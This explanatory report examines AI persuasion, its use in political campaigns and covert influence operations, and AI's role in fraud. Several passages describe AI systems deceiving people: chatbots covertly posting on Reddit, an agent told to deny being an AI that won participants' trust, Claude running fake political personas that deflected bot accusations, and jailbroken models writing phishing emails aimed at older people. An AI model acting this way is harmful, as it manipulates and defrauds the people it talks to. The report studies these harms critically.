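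The university issued a formal warning to the lead researcher but at first declined to stop publication, saying the project had yielded important insights and that the risks were minimal. After Reddit's chief lawyer said the company was considering legal action, the university announced an investigation and said the results would not be published, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*.

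The results of the Reddit test and the eight-week experiment are compatible because everyone on r/ChangeMyView had chosen the topic, asked for counterarguments and set aside time to read them, so they were certain to receive the message and unusually likely to accept it. The Reddit test shows that AI persuasion can work on people who don't know they are in a study, at least when they have asked for an argument. They may also not recognise that the argument comes from AI, since the researchers reported that no user had suggested that AI wrote the comments.

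### Grok and South Africa

For several hours in May 2025, Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, kept bringing up "white genocide", the conspiracy theory that white South Africans are the victims of a genocide, in reply to unrelated questions. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) describes one case in which a baseball podcast had asked about a player's statistics.

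xAI blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions, which had directed it to give a particular response on a political topic. According to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025), the company said that someone had got round its process for reviewing such changes. It promised to publish Grok's instructions and set up a round-the-clock monitoring team, SpaceDaily reported.

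Nobody measured whether Grok changed any opinions, but the incident shows how easily someone with access can alter a chatbot that many people use. It also supports the view that crude attempts fail quickly, because users noticed within hours and mocked the answers. However, the public hears mainly about attempts that users notice. A chatbot that gave slightly slanted answers only to people who asked about South Africa might never have made the news.

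### How often politics comes up

How much a chatbot's owner could achieve therefore depends on how often people ask the chatbot about politics. The best figures come from Anthropic. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analysed 250,000 American conversations with Claude from one week in September, and Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) gives figures for Election Day. Free Systems' *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude*, an independent analysis of Anthropic's public data, covers April and May.

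| Period in 2026 | Kind of conversation | Share of US Claude conversations |
|---|---|---|
| April and May | Mainly about politics or public records | About 0.5% |
| September | Touched on politics, policy or social issues | 5.75% |
| September | About elections or voting | 0.51% |
| September | Asked whom or what to vote for | 0.01% |
| Election Day | Touched on politics | About 10% |
| Election Day | About elections or voting | More than 5% |

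In spring, politics ranked 66th of 189 topics, level with home furnishing. Only 3% of political conversations ended in advice or a recommendation, and most of the others produced an explanation or a summary. Velez and colleagues cite the September figures as evidence that chatbots have few opportunities to persuade.

The Election Day figures, which Anthropic published a week after the paper, weaken that argument. The share of conversations about elections or voting was about ten times as high as in September. Many people only wanted practical information, such as where to vote. But an owner who wanted to influence an election would care most about the days just before it, when an effect would also have the least time to fade.

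It is less clear whether political use is growing as a share of the total. Anthropic's *Elections and AI in 2024* reports that election-related activity made up just over 1% of all use of the company's products in the weeks before the 2024 presidential election. That figure covers several weeks and every country, so it isn't comparable with a figure for a single day in the United States. The number of people using Claude is certainly growing, since Anthropic reports that more people used it during the 2026 midterms than during any earlier American election. Claude's users may also differ from those of ChatGPT, which has a much larger audience.

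Reporters have found voters who use chatbots to help them choose candidates. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) describes Adam Johnson, a graphic designer in West Virginia who spent hours going through his ballot with ChatGPT. He explained his principles, and the chatbot compared the candidates with them but said it shouldn't tell him how to vote. Other voters used chatbots to compare candidates for governor or check viral claims. McQue (2026) reported in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* that chatbots were getting voting facts wrong and recommending candidates.

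Chatbots could probably sway voters most in minor contests. Anthropic found that people were much more likely to ask for help with a decision when it concerned a judicial race or a ballot measure. Velez and colleagues argue that people who discuss politics with a chatbot tend to be politically engaged and therefore hard to persuade. That is plausible for a presidential race, but even an engaged voter may know nothing about two candidates for county judge. Someone who asks about them will read the whole answer and have no opinion to defend. In the earlier election experiments, too, chatbots moved people much further on a state ballot measure than on Trump and Harris.

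This kind of influence can occur without a hidden instruction. Rafael Batista, a researcher at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that a chatbot may select information that favours the side a voter already leans towards. The voter then becomes more confident without necessarily having learned more. Johnson called ChatGPT "a people pleaser".

### Do the experiments mislead?

Simon thinks that reaching people is harder than persuading them, and that changing a view someone already holds is harder still. These obstacles would also limit well-meant uses, such as persuading people to stop smoking. The eight-week experiment supports him but makes the problem of attention more specific. The researchers had people's attention for thousands of conversations, but they didn't have it for the subject of basic income.

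In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) calls the laboratory results "easy-mode persuasion". Participants volunteer to read long messages, tend to trust the chatbot and, he suspects, don't hold their views very strongly, whereas a canvasser has to get people's attention before they shut the door. Tadepalli also sees no sign that AI persuasion worked in the 2026 midterms or in foreign influence operations, and concludes that success in studies doesn't carry over to the real world.

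The eight-week experiment helps to separate these explanations. The researchers recruited the same kind of people in the same way for the open and covert arguments, so unusually persuadable volunteers can't explain why one kind of argument worked ten times as well as the other. The setting must have mattered a great deal. The choice of participants may matter too. When the researchers tested openly persuasive conversations about basic income on members of a paid online panel, the effects were 0.56 standard deviations with DeepSeek and 0.82 with Claude, compared with 0.36 among registered voters. The two tests may have differed in other ways, though.

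Tadepalli's broader conclusion goes too far, because the Reddit test did find persuasion in a real setting, though one that favoured it. The lack of visible effects in an election is also weak evidence, because thousands of influences shape the result and a half-point shift would be almost impossible to trace to chatbots. The lack of visible effects does count against the idea that AI can already swing elections at will.

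Linch, who writes for the research organisation Forethought, makes a best guess that AI persuasion in general is currently between the level of the median person and that of the median professional, such as a salesperson or diplomat at work. He accepts that AI beats experts in narrow experiments, but gives more weight to his impression that it has had little influence in the world. He is moderately uncertain, and thinks researchers and real operators may both be failing to get the most out of the models. He also considers the Reddit test unusually realistic because it involved lying, as real manipulation would.

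His estimate depends partly on what counts as ability. He includes building relationships and attracting attention, and a text chatbot may well be worse at these than a good salesperson. Under that definition, weak real-world results are evidence of limited ability. If ability means how well a model argues once someone is listening, the same results are much weaker evidence of it, because the cause may be that nobody was listening or that few operators have seriously tried.

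### Trust, growth and close votes

One reply to the sceptics is that people may come to trust a chatbot that they use every day for years. The evidence so far gives this little support. The effect didn't grow in weekly surveys over the eight weeks. People who trusted the chatbot beforehand moved by 0.060 standard deviations, compared with 0.021 for those who didn't, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The five-day experiment had also found no sign that remembering people made a chatbot more persuasive. But these tests were all far shorter than the time many people have already spent using ChatGPT, and the participants hadn't chosen the chatbot themselves.

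Another reply is that a small share of a very large number can still be large. Free Systems compares chatbots to Facebook, whose executives used to point out that politics made up only about 6% of what users saw. Many people still thought the site could influence elections. If Americans had 100 million conversations with a chatbot in a week and asked for voting advice in 0.01% of them, that would be 10,000 requests. These could matter in local races if many came from the same place, but would hardly matter if they came from all over the country.

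Velez and colleagues say that effects as small as theirs could matter in a close election. Suppose 40% of a town's voters use a chatbot whose owner supports the bus tax, and half of those users oppose the tax. If one in a hundred of those opponents switches to yes, the yes vote rises by 0.2 percentage points and the gap between the two sides changes by 0.4 points, which would decide only a very close vote. The margin of error around the 1-point estimate runs from a 1.6-point shift in the opposite direction to a 3.7-point shift in the intended one.

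## What have political campaigns and covert operators gained from it?

Campaigns have gained a cheap way to talk with the few voters who reply, and covert operators have gained faster writing and less office work. Neither has shown that AI persuaded many people. For campaigns, a rough calculation suggests a few hundred extra supporters for every million people they text. Covert operators may gain more by using AI to make a view look widely held than by using it to argue for that view.

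### What a persuaded voter costs

Laboratory experiments leave out the cost of getting people's attention. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) tried to include it. They estimated, as mentioned earlier, that persuading one voter costs $48 to $75 with AI and $100 with usual campaign methods.

Their first experiment, in December 2024, found no clear difference between a chatbot and a three-minute video. Each raised support for letting illegal immigrants pay the lower tuition fees at state colleges by about 13 percentage points. About 5 points remained five weeks later, which the researchers treated as the lasting effect. They calculated the cost of one extra supporter by dividing the cost of reaching one person by the effect on that person.

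| Method | Cost per person reached | Assumed lasting effect (pp) | Cost per extra supporter |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube advert that viewers can't skip | $0.05 | 0.05 | $100 |
| Chatbot, promoted with adverts on Meta | $3.68 | 5 | $74 |
| Chatbot, promoted on Meta with a $1 reward | $2.64 | 5 | $53 |
| Chatbot, offered to a paid survey panel | $2.39 | 5 | $48 |

The researchers ran the Meta adverts for real. They spent $199.74 on the first set and got 55 conversations, counting anyone who typed at least one message. The computing cost about five cents per conversation, so nearly all the money went on getting people to start one. The journal version puts the top of the range at $75, according to Hedrih (2026), in *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?*

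The comparison depends heavily on an assumption that favours the chatbot. Chen and colleagues asked 12 academics and campaign professionals how much of the video's effect would remain when people at home could look away. The median answer was 14%, and the lowest was 1%. They used 1% because earlier field studies had often found that campaigns persuade hardly anyone and that experts overestimate persuasion. But they assumed that the chatbot would keep 100% of its laboratory effect, which they acknowledge may be too generous.

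Using the experts' median, the YouTube advert would cost about $7 per supporter, far less than any of the chatbots. Chatbots have improved since then, and in newer experiments by Chen and colleagues they were about one and a half times as persuasive as a campaign video on the same immigration question. That would lower the cheapest chatbot's cost per supporter from $48 to about $32, which is still more than the advert's, so the estimate doesn't establish that AI is the cheaper method.

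Chatbots were also hard to scale. The survey panel had about 110,000 active American users, and if all of them took part, the campaign would gain about 5,500 extra supporters. Of the 8,253 people who saw the Meta advert offering a dollar, only 73 typed two or more messages. At that rate, showing the advert to 130 million adults would gain an estimated 57,000 supporters.

### What a million texts might gain

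Campaigns can avoid some of this cost by texting voters whose phone numbers they already have. Tadepalli reports that one 2026 campaign told CBS News 1.7% of the voters it targeted replied to its chatbot, and 10% to 20% of those who replied stayed for an hour or more.

Suppose a campaign texts a million people and gets the same response. About 17,000 reply, and if 15% of those stay, the campaign has 2,550 long conversations. Chen and colleagues found that GPT-5 raised support by about 21 percentage points when it argued for a policy. If these conversations had the same effect, which is a generous assumption, the campaign would gain about 535 supporters, or roughly one for every 1,900 people it texted.

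The first row of this table shows that calculation. Each of the others changes one assumption.

| Assumption changed | Reply (%) | Stay (%) | Effect (pp) | Supporters gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.7 | 15 | 21 | 535 |
| Fewer people reply | 1 | 15 | 21 | 315 |
| More people reply | 5 | 15 | 21 | 1,575 |
| Only a lasting effect counts | 1.7 | 15 | 5 | About 130 |

The 21-point figure is generous because it comes from paid participants who all opposed the policy beforehand and answered straight after the conversation. Some people who reply to a campaign's text will already support the candidate, so the campaign can't gain their support. But the example also assumes that short exchanges persuade nobody. If all 17,000 people who replied became 5 percentage points more likely to support the candidate, the campaign would gain 850 supporters.

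Assuming a price of three cents a text, a million texts cost $30,000, or about $56 for each of the 535 supporters. If only the 5-point effect lasts, the cost rises to about $235 per supporter. Neither figure includes the texting company's fee.

### How campaigns used AI texting and calls

NPR's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* reports that in the 2026 midterms, a person usually still wrote and sent the first text, and an AI took over when somebody replied. The campaign gives the AI approved material beforehand. Convos, one of the companies selling the service, advises its clients to open with a short introduction and a question. Its chatbot answers replies within 30 seconds, in any language. KSL's *Political campaigns are using AI to talk you into voting for candidates* reports that the chatbot draws on the candidate's website, past remarks and talking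 points, and that voters can text the same number with new questions for the rest of the campaign.

Convos worked with ten campaigns in 2025 and aimed to work with more than 100 in 2026. By July it had about half that many. The total number of campaigns across all companies is unknown, partly because many clients don't want to admit using AI.

The campaign of Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, used chatbots to text voters because he wanted more of them to feel that someone was listening. Parsi did this though he describes himself as "personally pretty against AI" and wants to block data centres that local people oppose. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* reports that such chatbots can hold thousands of conversations in a day. They record what voters care about, and only some of the chatbots try to change voters' minds.

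That record may be more useful to a campaign than the persuasion. A candidate who learns that hundreds of people are asking about the same hospital closure can talk about it in the next speech. But the people who reply are a tiny and unusual group, so treating them as typical voters could easily mislead a campaign.

The largest documented case comes from the 2026 race for a seat on Wisconsin's Supreme Court, in which a group called Defend Our Courts used a Convos chatbot to promote Chris Taylor to voters it had identified as undecided. The chatbot introduced itself as a virtual assistant and offered to answer questions about Taylor's record. The group told Wisconsin Public Radio that it had texted more than 1.1 million people and that over 10,000 (about 0.9%) had responded.

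Companies that sell AI texting tend to quote higher response rates. Marty Santalucia of Vector Political told NPR that 5% to 10% of people respond. But he also said the company had sent 2.5 million texts and had 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or about one per 100 texts. Both claims could be true if each person received several texts. aKillion and its partner Subtext advertised a peak of 4.77%, but reported 2% for a campaign of nearly 71,000 texts in Washington, according to CMOtech. The 1.7% in the worked example therefore looks typical or slightly high.

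Reply rates may also fall as more campaigns adopt the method. Stefanie Party, a Cleveland voter who was getting up to five political texts a day, told NPR she had no idea who was behind them, even when an AI's messages were presented as good information. Jessica Alter, whose organisation helps Democrats with digital campaigning, said political texting worked until campaigns overused it. AI removes the need for volunteers to answer replies, which gives every campaign a reason to send the same people even more texts.

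Ahead of the 2024 elections, Shamaine Daniels, a Democratic candidate for Congress in Pennsylvania, used a chatbot called Ashley that could phone voters and hold a conversation, iNFOnews reported. In California, a congressional candidate named Dixon used Jennifer, a similar caller from the same company, Civox. Dixon said people were shocked at how good it was, according to Dawn's *AI bot ‘Jennifer’ calling California voters for Congress hopeful*. Neither account includes a comparison with voters who got no call, so they don't show whether the calls won votes.

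The calls were on a much larger scale in India's 2024 general election, with Wired reporting an industry estimate of more than 50 million calls in cloned voices in the two months before voting began. A call that greets a voter by name in a politician's cloned voice may sound personal, but it is a recorded message if the voter can't reply, so the estimate doesn't show how many Indians had a conversation with an AI.

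### Adverts and election results

AI-made adverts were much more visible in the midterms than chatbots. Tadepalli reports that campaigns spent at least $187 million on them, and that Republicans accounted for about 90% of that. AI can make an advert cheaper to produce, but the advert is still a broadcast, so the experiments on conversation don't apply to it.

Tadepalli argues that if AI messages had changed many minds, Republicans should have done better than the polls predicted. Instead, they lost badly, and polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. This is some evidence against a large effect from the adverts. We can infer little from it about chatbots, because Democrats such as Parsi used those too, and Convos worked for a group that wanted Democrats to elect Taylor.

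Even for adverts, the inference is limited because Republicans might have lost by more without them. For texting, a gain of 535 supporters among a million people is about 0.05%, and the polls in those key races were wrong by about 80 times that.

Campaigns also tried to influence the chatbots that voters already use. A study described in NOTUS's *Democrats Are Getting Some Answers to Their Chatbot Problems* found that chatbots often cite YouTube clips of old interviews, as well as party platforms and campaign websites. It advised campaigns to publish a clear page on each issue that starts with a problem, as voters' questions to chatbots do. Campaigns don't need to get voters' attention this way, because the voters have already asked, but nobody has measured how many votes the approach gains.

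### What covert operators use AI for

An influence operation is an organised attempt to sway the public while hiding who is behind it. Most of what outsiders know about how these operations use AI comes from the companies whose models the operators used. OpenAI rates the reach of each operation on the Breakout Scale, which the investigator Ben Nimmo devised in 2020, before he joined the company.

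| Category | How far the operation has spread |
|---|---|
| 1 | One platform, and no further than the community where it started |
| 2 | Several platforms, or several communities on one platform, but not both |
| 3 | Several communities on several platforms |
| 4 | Mainstream media repeat its claims |
| 5 | Celebrities or other prominent people repeat its claims |
| 6 | It leads to a government response or other real-world action, or calls for violence |

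Tadepalli notes that none of the five operations in OpenAI's first report, in 2024, scored above 2, and that some had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. More recent operations have not necessarily done better. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* puts a group of accounts it calls "Tech and Tariffs" in Category 1. The group's posts on X included a cartoon smearing the Philippine president. OpenAI saw signs of a link to other accounts that spread Chinese propaganda, but could not confirm it.

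Much of the work that operators give to AI is clerical. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of accounts, probably from China, that targeted American debates about AI and that OpenAI banned in June 2026. Some of the accounts posed as Americans or Chinese immigrants and encouraged an influencer who was criticising the United States. According to OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026), they also asked ChatGPT for code to log in to social media automatically, and had it sort lists of usernames and polish their work reports. In August, OpenAI banned Russian accounts that had promoted the International Burke Institute, which calls itself an expert community based in Israel (OpenAI, *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia*, 2026).

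AI also lets a single operation publish more propaganda. In *Generative propaganda* (PNAS Nexus, 2025), Morgan Wack and colleagues studied DCWeekly, a website with ties to Russia that posed as an American news outlet. In September 2023, the site began using a language model to rewrite other outlets' articles, and it then published more articles on a wider range of subjects. In a survey experiment, readers found articles from before and after the change about equally persuasive.

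The evidence for the change in output is a before-and-after comparison, so something else, such as a bigger budget, could have contributed. Still, the study suggests that the site published more without losing quality. It doesn't show that the additional articles brought in more readers. They were also ordinary articles, so the operators didn't need a chatbot that could hold a conversation.

Some operations aim to silence people, and the Breakout Scale is a poor measure of those. In February 2026, OpenAI disclosed that ChatGPT had refused to help a user linked to Chinese law enforcement plan a campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister. The same user had asked it to edit status reports on a wider effort against critics of the Chinese government, which OpenAI called "large-scale, resource-intensive and sustained", according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence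 Operations* (2026). MLex's *OpenAI says it disrupted AI use in Chinese operation against Japanese PM* (2026) adds that the effort used thousands of fake accounts to report dissidents to social media companies. An operation that gets a dissident's account suspended has succeeded without persuading any readers, but it could still score only 1 on the Breakout Scale.

Governments have also disclosed operations. In July 2024, the US Justice Department announced it had seized two web domains and searched 968 X accounts while investigating a Russian "bot farm" that used AI to create fictitious American personas. The number of accounts gives some idea of the effort involved, but not of whether anyone believed them.

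### Synthetic consensus

In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026) argue that the main danger is coordination between accounts. They define a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that have lasting identities and memories and pursue shared goals while varying what they write. The agents also adapt to people's reactions, need little human oversight and can work across several platforms.

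Such a swarm could create synthetic consensus, a false impression that many people agree. Suppose Ruth, the pensioner in the bus-tax example, looks at her town's online group to see what the neighbours think. She finds 40 comments, 30 of which support the tax. The supporters seem to include a nurse, a shopkeeper and several parents, but one operator runs 25 of their accounts. Without those 25, five comments support the tax and ten oppose it. Ruth may change her mind because she thinks most of the town disagrees with her, even if none of the comments contains a good argument.

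This would avoid two limits of the chatbots described earlier. Ruth wouldn't have to start a conversation with an AI, and the messages wouldn't have to be long. Schroeder and colleagues argue that people are swayed more by what their peers seem to think than by evidence. They also worry about the "wisdom of crowds", the tendency of a group's combined judgement to be better than an expert's, which depends on people judging independently.

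Independence matters because it can make a majority more accurate than any of its members. If 101 people judge a yes-or-no question independently, and each has a 60% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. If one operator secretly controls 60 of the 101 votes, the operator decides the majority. An observer who sees 101 names can't tell from the count which case it is.

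Schroeder and colleagues describe harms that AI could cause, and they call those harms conditional. Their main historical example is the large Twitter operation that Russia's Internet Research Agency ran with human staff during the 2016 American election. Just 1% of users saw 70% of its posts, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues think AI can overcome the limits on cost and speed that human staff faced. But if the main problem was that few people saw the posts, writing them faster would not solve it. AI would have to help the accounts get into communities where they had no audience before, which Schroeder and colleagues expect it to do by mapping social networks and testing millions of variations of a message.

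They also describe ways a swarm could do harm without convincing anyone directly. They think a pro-Russian network called Pravda already uses one of these, filling the web with false articles so that future language models learn from them. A swarm could also harass journalists and politicians until they withdraw from public life. Operators might even want people to discover the fake accounts, because people who suspect everyone online is a bot may stop trusting real people.

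### How close real operations have come

No operation described here clearly meets the whole definition of a swarm, but one that Anthropic uncovered in 2025 comes closest. In it, Claude helped to run more than 100 fake political personas. A file recorded each persona's activity and changing political position, which kept the persona consistent across platforms and languages. Software Plaza's *Claude AI exploited in global influence campaign using 100+ fake political personas* reports that the personas often deflected accusations of being bots with humour or sarcasm. Anthropic's researchers thought this patient approach was harder to detect than an attempt to go viral, and potentially more effective, but they did not measure anyone's opinions.

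A simpler network on X looks more like an attempt at synthetic consensus. *Digital yard signs*, an analysis from Clemson University, describes accounts that only replied to other people's posts and did not respond when someone answered them. The accounts had an average of 23.8 followers, most of them apparently fake, and their posts had received a total of 2,453 reposts and 3,131 likes by mid-September.

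Those low numbers don't show that the method failed, because reposts and likes are the wrong test of it. A yard sign works, if it works at all, by showing passers-by that a candidate has supporters, and these posts could work in the same way. A typical post from the network got several dozen views, which an account with no real followers can get by replying to someone who has many. To find out whether the replies worked, researchers would have to ask people who had seen them how popular they thought the candidate was, and compare their answers with those of similar people who hadn't.

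The Chinese law-enforcement effort used thousands of accounts, the scale that Schroeder and colleagues worry about. But it was resource-intensive, and someone was still writing status reports about it, so it doesn't seem to have run with little human oversight. On the current evidence, AI has made fake accounts easier to run and their posts easier to write, but people still seem to do much of the organising.

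### Why success would be hard to see

Companies can disclose only the operations they catch, and careful operators are less likely to be caught. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers influence operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, but a company can see only how people use its own models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) points out that operators may use different models at different stages of their work. According to Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026), some have moved to open-source models after Anthropic's safeguards hindered them. They can run those models on their own computers, where no AI company monitors their use.

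Even a known operation is hard to evaluate, because investigators can count posts and views but rarely know what readers thought before and after. They also have no control group of people who never saw the posts. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* had a control group, and needed more than 3,000 participants to detect a very small shift.

The lack of visible success is more reassuring the more likely we would be to notice a success. Suppose we initially give an operation a 50% chance of having worked. If a successful operation would leave clear evidence only 20% of the time, finding none should lower our estimate to about 44%. If it would leave clear evidence 90% of the time, our estimate should fall to about 9%.

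An operation that moved a national vote by five points would probably be discovered. Polls might show an unexplained swing, and journalists and intelligence agencies would have strong reasons to look for the cause. The lack of any such discovery is therefore fairly good evidence that AI-run accounts have not had effects that large. But an operation that persuaded a few hundred voters in a local race, or drove a few dissidents off social media, could succeed without anyone outside it finding out.

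## Has it made fraud and the exploitation of vulnerable people worse?

AI has made it cheaper to run scams that depend on long conversations, and has probably helped criminals defraud more people. Nobody has measured how many more, because victims often can't tell whether a model wrote to them. Chatbots can also harm people who depend on them, even when no criminal is involved. The largest study found severe signs of this in fewer than one in a thousand conversations, which can still add up to many people.

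### How a long scam works

In a romance scam, a criminal poses as a friend or lover to get money. In an investment scam, the criminal promises profits that don't exist. Many gangs combine the two, which *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025) calls romance-baiting. Between 2022 and 2025, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues interviewed 145 insiders, many of them trafficked by gangs into scam compounds in Southeast Asia, and five victims for the paper.

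The scam begins with workers messaging large numbers of strangers and dropping anyone who seems poor or suspicious. They spend weeks or months building trust by chatting with the target every day as a friend or partner. Then a senior specialist takes over and persuades the victim to put money into a fake investment platform, which displays false profits to encourage larger payments.

AI helps fraudsters most with making contact and building trust, because these stages consist mainly of typed conversation. They also take up most of the labour. In one operation in Myanmar with about 300 staff, 87% worked on them. The other 13% included managers, money launderers, technical staff and the specialists who asked victims for money.

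Gressel and colleagues asked 34 scam insiders about AI from late 2024 onwards, and all of them said they used ChatGPT in their daily work, mainly to translate messages, improve the style and draft replies. A minority described trials in which one worker used a model to keep up several conversations at once. Nobody described a scam in which AI did all the work of building a victim's trust. Insiders said the main obstacle to this was cost, because trafficked workers were still cheaper than a model.

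Gangs also want specialists to ask for the money, since a mistake at that point can waste weeks of work, and this limits what they can gain from automation. In an operation of 300 people, about 260 make contact and build trust. If AI let each of them handle twice as many conversations, the specialists would have twice as many victims to deal with. The gang would then have to find more specialists or choose its targets more carefully, so halving the cost of winning trust wouldn't automatically double the number of victims.

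Reaching people is less of a problem for criminals than for political campaigns, because each success is worth much more. Losses averaged about $118,500 per investment fraud complaint in the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026). If a gang messages 10,000 people and one of them loses that much, the gang makes almost $12 per person contacted. A political campaign that messaged 10,000 voters would gain about five supporters at the response rates in the earlier texting example.

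### Can AI win trust as well as a person?

In a small experiment, people trusted an AI more than a human after a week of texting. Gressel and colleagues told 22 participants that they would get to know two people online. One was a university staff member, and the other was an AI agent running mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and instructed to deny being an AI. Participants were supposed to chat with each for at least 15 minutes a day.

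On the seventh day, both partners asked the participant to install a harmless app. The AI persuaded 46% of participants (about ten people), and the human partners persuaded 18% (about four). Participants also gave the AI higher scores on questionnaires about trust. A gap that large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time if participants trusted both partners equally.

The result for the app is weaker evidence because the difference is only about six people. The two partners also recommended different apps for different reasons. The AI suggested a productivity app and the humans suggested a puzzle app, so some participants may have preferred the productivity app itself.

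The human partners had six hours of training and no experience of fraud. Gressel and colleagues accept that real scammers, with months of practice, would probably do better. The participants had also agreed to keep talking, whereas a scammer's target can stop replying. Installing a free app is a much smaller step than sending someone your savings. The experiment therefore shows that an AI can pass as a caring friend for a week, but not that it would outperform an experienced criminal.

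The researchers had instructed the AI to write only 10 to 30 words at a time and had added delays of several minutes, so its success needs a different explanation from the one that fits political persuasion, where AI gained its lead over expert debaters by writing a lot very quickly. Participants mentioned its attentiveness. One said it was interested in everything he told it and "made me feel heard and understood". Participants sent the AI 70% to 80% of their messages.

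### Scam emails and older people

Many scams don't need a long conversation. In phishing, a criminal sends a message that tricks people into opening a harmful link or giving away information. Heiding and Lermen (2025), in *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, worked with Reuters journalists to test AI-written phishing emails on 108 older volunteers from two groups in California. They sent 268 emails, and 12 of the volunteers (11%) clicked on a link.

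The researchers sent no human-written emails for comparison, so the test doesn't show that AI made the scam more effective. The 11% counts people who clicked, none of whom lost anything. But the volunteers knew they were in a study about emails, which may have made them more careful. One man who clicked, an 85-year-old retired doctor, said he had recently nearly lost money in a real scam, but his bank had declined the payment.

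An earlier experiment, *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), compared emails that AI models wrote to target particular individuals with emails by human experts. Recipients clicked on links in 54% of the AI emails, the same share as for the experts' emails, and in 12% of the control emails. AI could therefore give a criminal with no skill at deception the same success rate as an expert, at much lower cost.

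The 54% can't be compared with the 11% among older people, because the emails, participants and methods differed. The lower figure is therefore not evidence that older people are harder to fool.

### What the loss figures count

Americans reported $20.9 billion in losses from internet crime to the FBI in 2025, a 26% increase on the year before. About 85% of this was fraud. Losses had been rising quickly for years:

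| Year | Reported losses ($ billion) | Increase on previous year (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 4.2 | – |
| 2021 | 6.9 | 64 |
| 2022 | 10.3 | 49 |
| 2023 | 12.5 | 21 |
| 2024 | 16.6 | 33 |
| 2025 | 20.9 | 26 |

Fraud losses more than doubled in the two years before OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, and doubled again in the three years after. The largest increases in dollars came in 2024 and 2025. Something other than chatbots must have caused the earlier growth, and it may have caused much of the later growth too. But AI may still have contributed, because losses might have levelled off without it.

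The FBI began to label complaints as "AI related" in 2025. It applied the label to 22,364 complaints, with losses of $893 million.

| Type of complaint, 2025 | Total losses ($ million) | Losses labelled AI related ($ million) | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All internet crime | 20,877 | 893 | 4 |
| Investment fraud | 8,649 | 632 | 7 |
| Romance and confidence fraud | 929 | 19 | 2 |
| All complaints from people aged 60 or over | 7,748 | 352 | 5 |

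Each complaint has only one crime type, so a fake romance that ended in a fake investment may count as investment fraud. The low figure for romance scams is therefore a poor guide to how often gangs use AI to fake affection.

The FBI's AI label means only that the complaint mentions AI. Suppose a widower loses $50,000 to a woman he met online, and a model wrote all her messages. If he never suspects this, his complaint won't mention AI and his loss won't be counted as AI related. Now suppose his neighbour sees a fake video of a celebrity and loses the same amount to a human scammer who does all the talking. If she mentions that AI made the video, the FBI will label her whole loss as AI related.

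The 7% figure for investment fraud is almost certainly too low as a measure of how often criminals use AI. The FBI attributes most cryptocurrency investment scams, which cost Americans $7.2 billion in 2025, to organised crime groups in Southeast Asia that use forced labour. Workers in groups of this kind told Gressel and colleagues that they used ChatGPT every day. The FBI also says that many victims don't realise how much AI may be involved.

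Even a perfect count of scams that used AI wouldn't show how much harm AI had added. A gang that uses ChatGPT to translate its messages might previously have used a human translator or an older translation program. Some of its victims would have lost their money anyway. To measure AI's effect, researchers would have to estimate how many people the gang would have defrauded without AI.

Changes in the number of complaints don't show whether AI has made fraud worse. The FBI received 52% more complaints about investment fraud in 2025 than in 2024, while the average loss fell from about $137,000 to $118,500. This could be because AI helped gangs reach more people, or because a larger share of victims came forward, including people with smaller losses.

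The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects American consumers, received more than a million reports in 2025 about scammers who pretended to be someone else, with losses of $3.5 billion (FTC, 2026). Its total for all scams was a record $15.9 billion, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says*. This total shouldn't be added to the FBI's, because the FTC's database includes reports from other government agencies and some losses may appear in both.

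The FTC testified that reported losses had risen by nearly 430% since 2020, largely because the number of people reporting losses of $100,000 or more had risen sharply (quoted in The Daily Hodl, 2026). That fits the growth of long investment scams, but those scams were growing before gangs had capable chatbots.

Most losses never reach these databases. The Spokesman-Review reports that the FTC put the true cost of fraud in 2024 at up to $195.9 billion. When so much goes unreported, a small change in the share that victims report can greatly change the official total. If victims reported 10% of their losses one year and 12% the next, the total would rise by 20% without any increase in fraud.

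European authorities are less precise. *IOCTA 2026* (2026), an assessment of internet crime by the EU police agency Europol, describes an "online fraud epidemic". According to ASIS International, the report found that AI helps criminals outside the EU send personalised messages to Europeans in large numbers. Europol also expects autonomous AI systems to automate parts of the process, according to a summary by Riehle. These are expert judgements about what criminals are doing, and they don't include an estimate of the money lost because of AI.

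Surveys can avoid the problem of unreported crime. In one by FRA, the European Union's agency for fundamental rights, 24% of people said they had been victims of online fraud, and 11% of those victims had experienced romance fraud. Repeating such a survey would show whether more people were losing money, although victims would still be poor judges of whether AI was involved.

### What automation means for forced workers

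The people who send scam messages are often victims themselves. Gressel and colleagues identified more than 500 suspected scam compounds in Cambodia, Myanmar, Laos and the Philippines. Many workers arrive because traffickers promised them an ordinary job, and they face violence if they miss their quotas. Managers keep them in debt by charging inflated prices for basic services, and one insider described a bill for "breathing seaside air".

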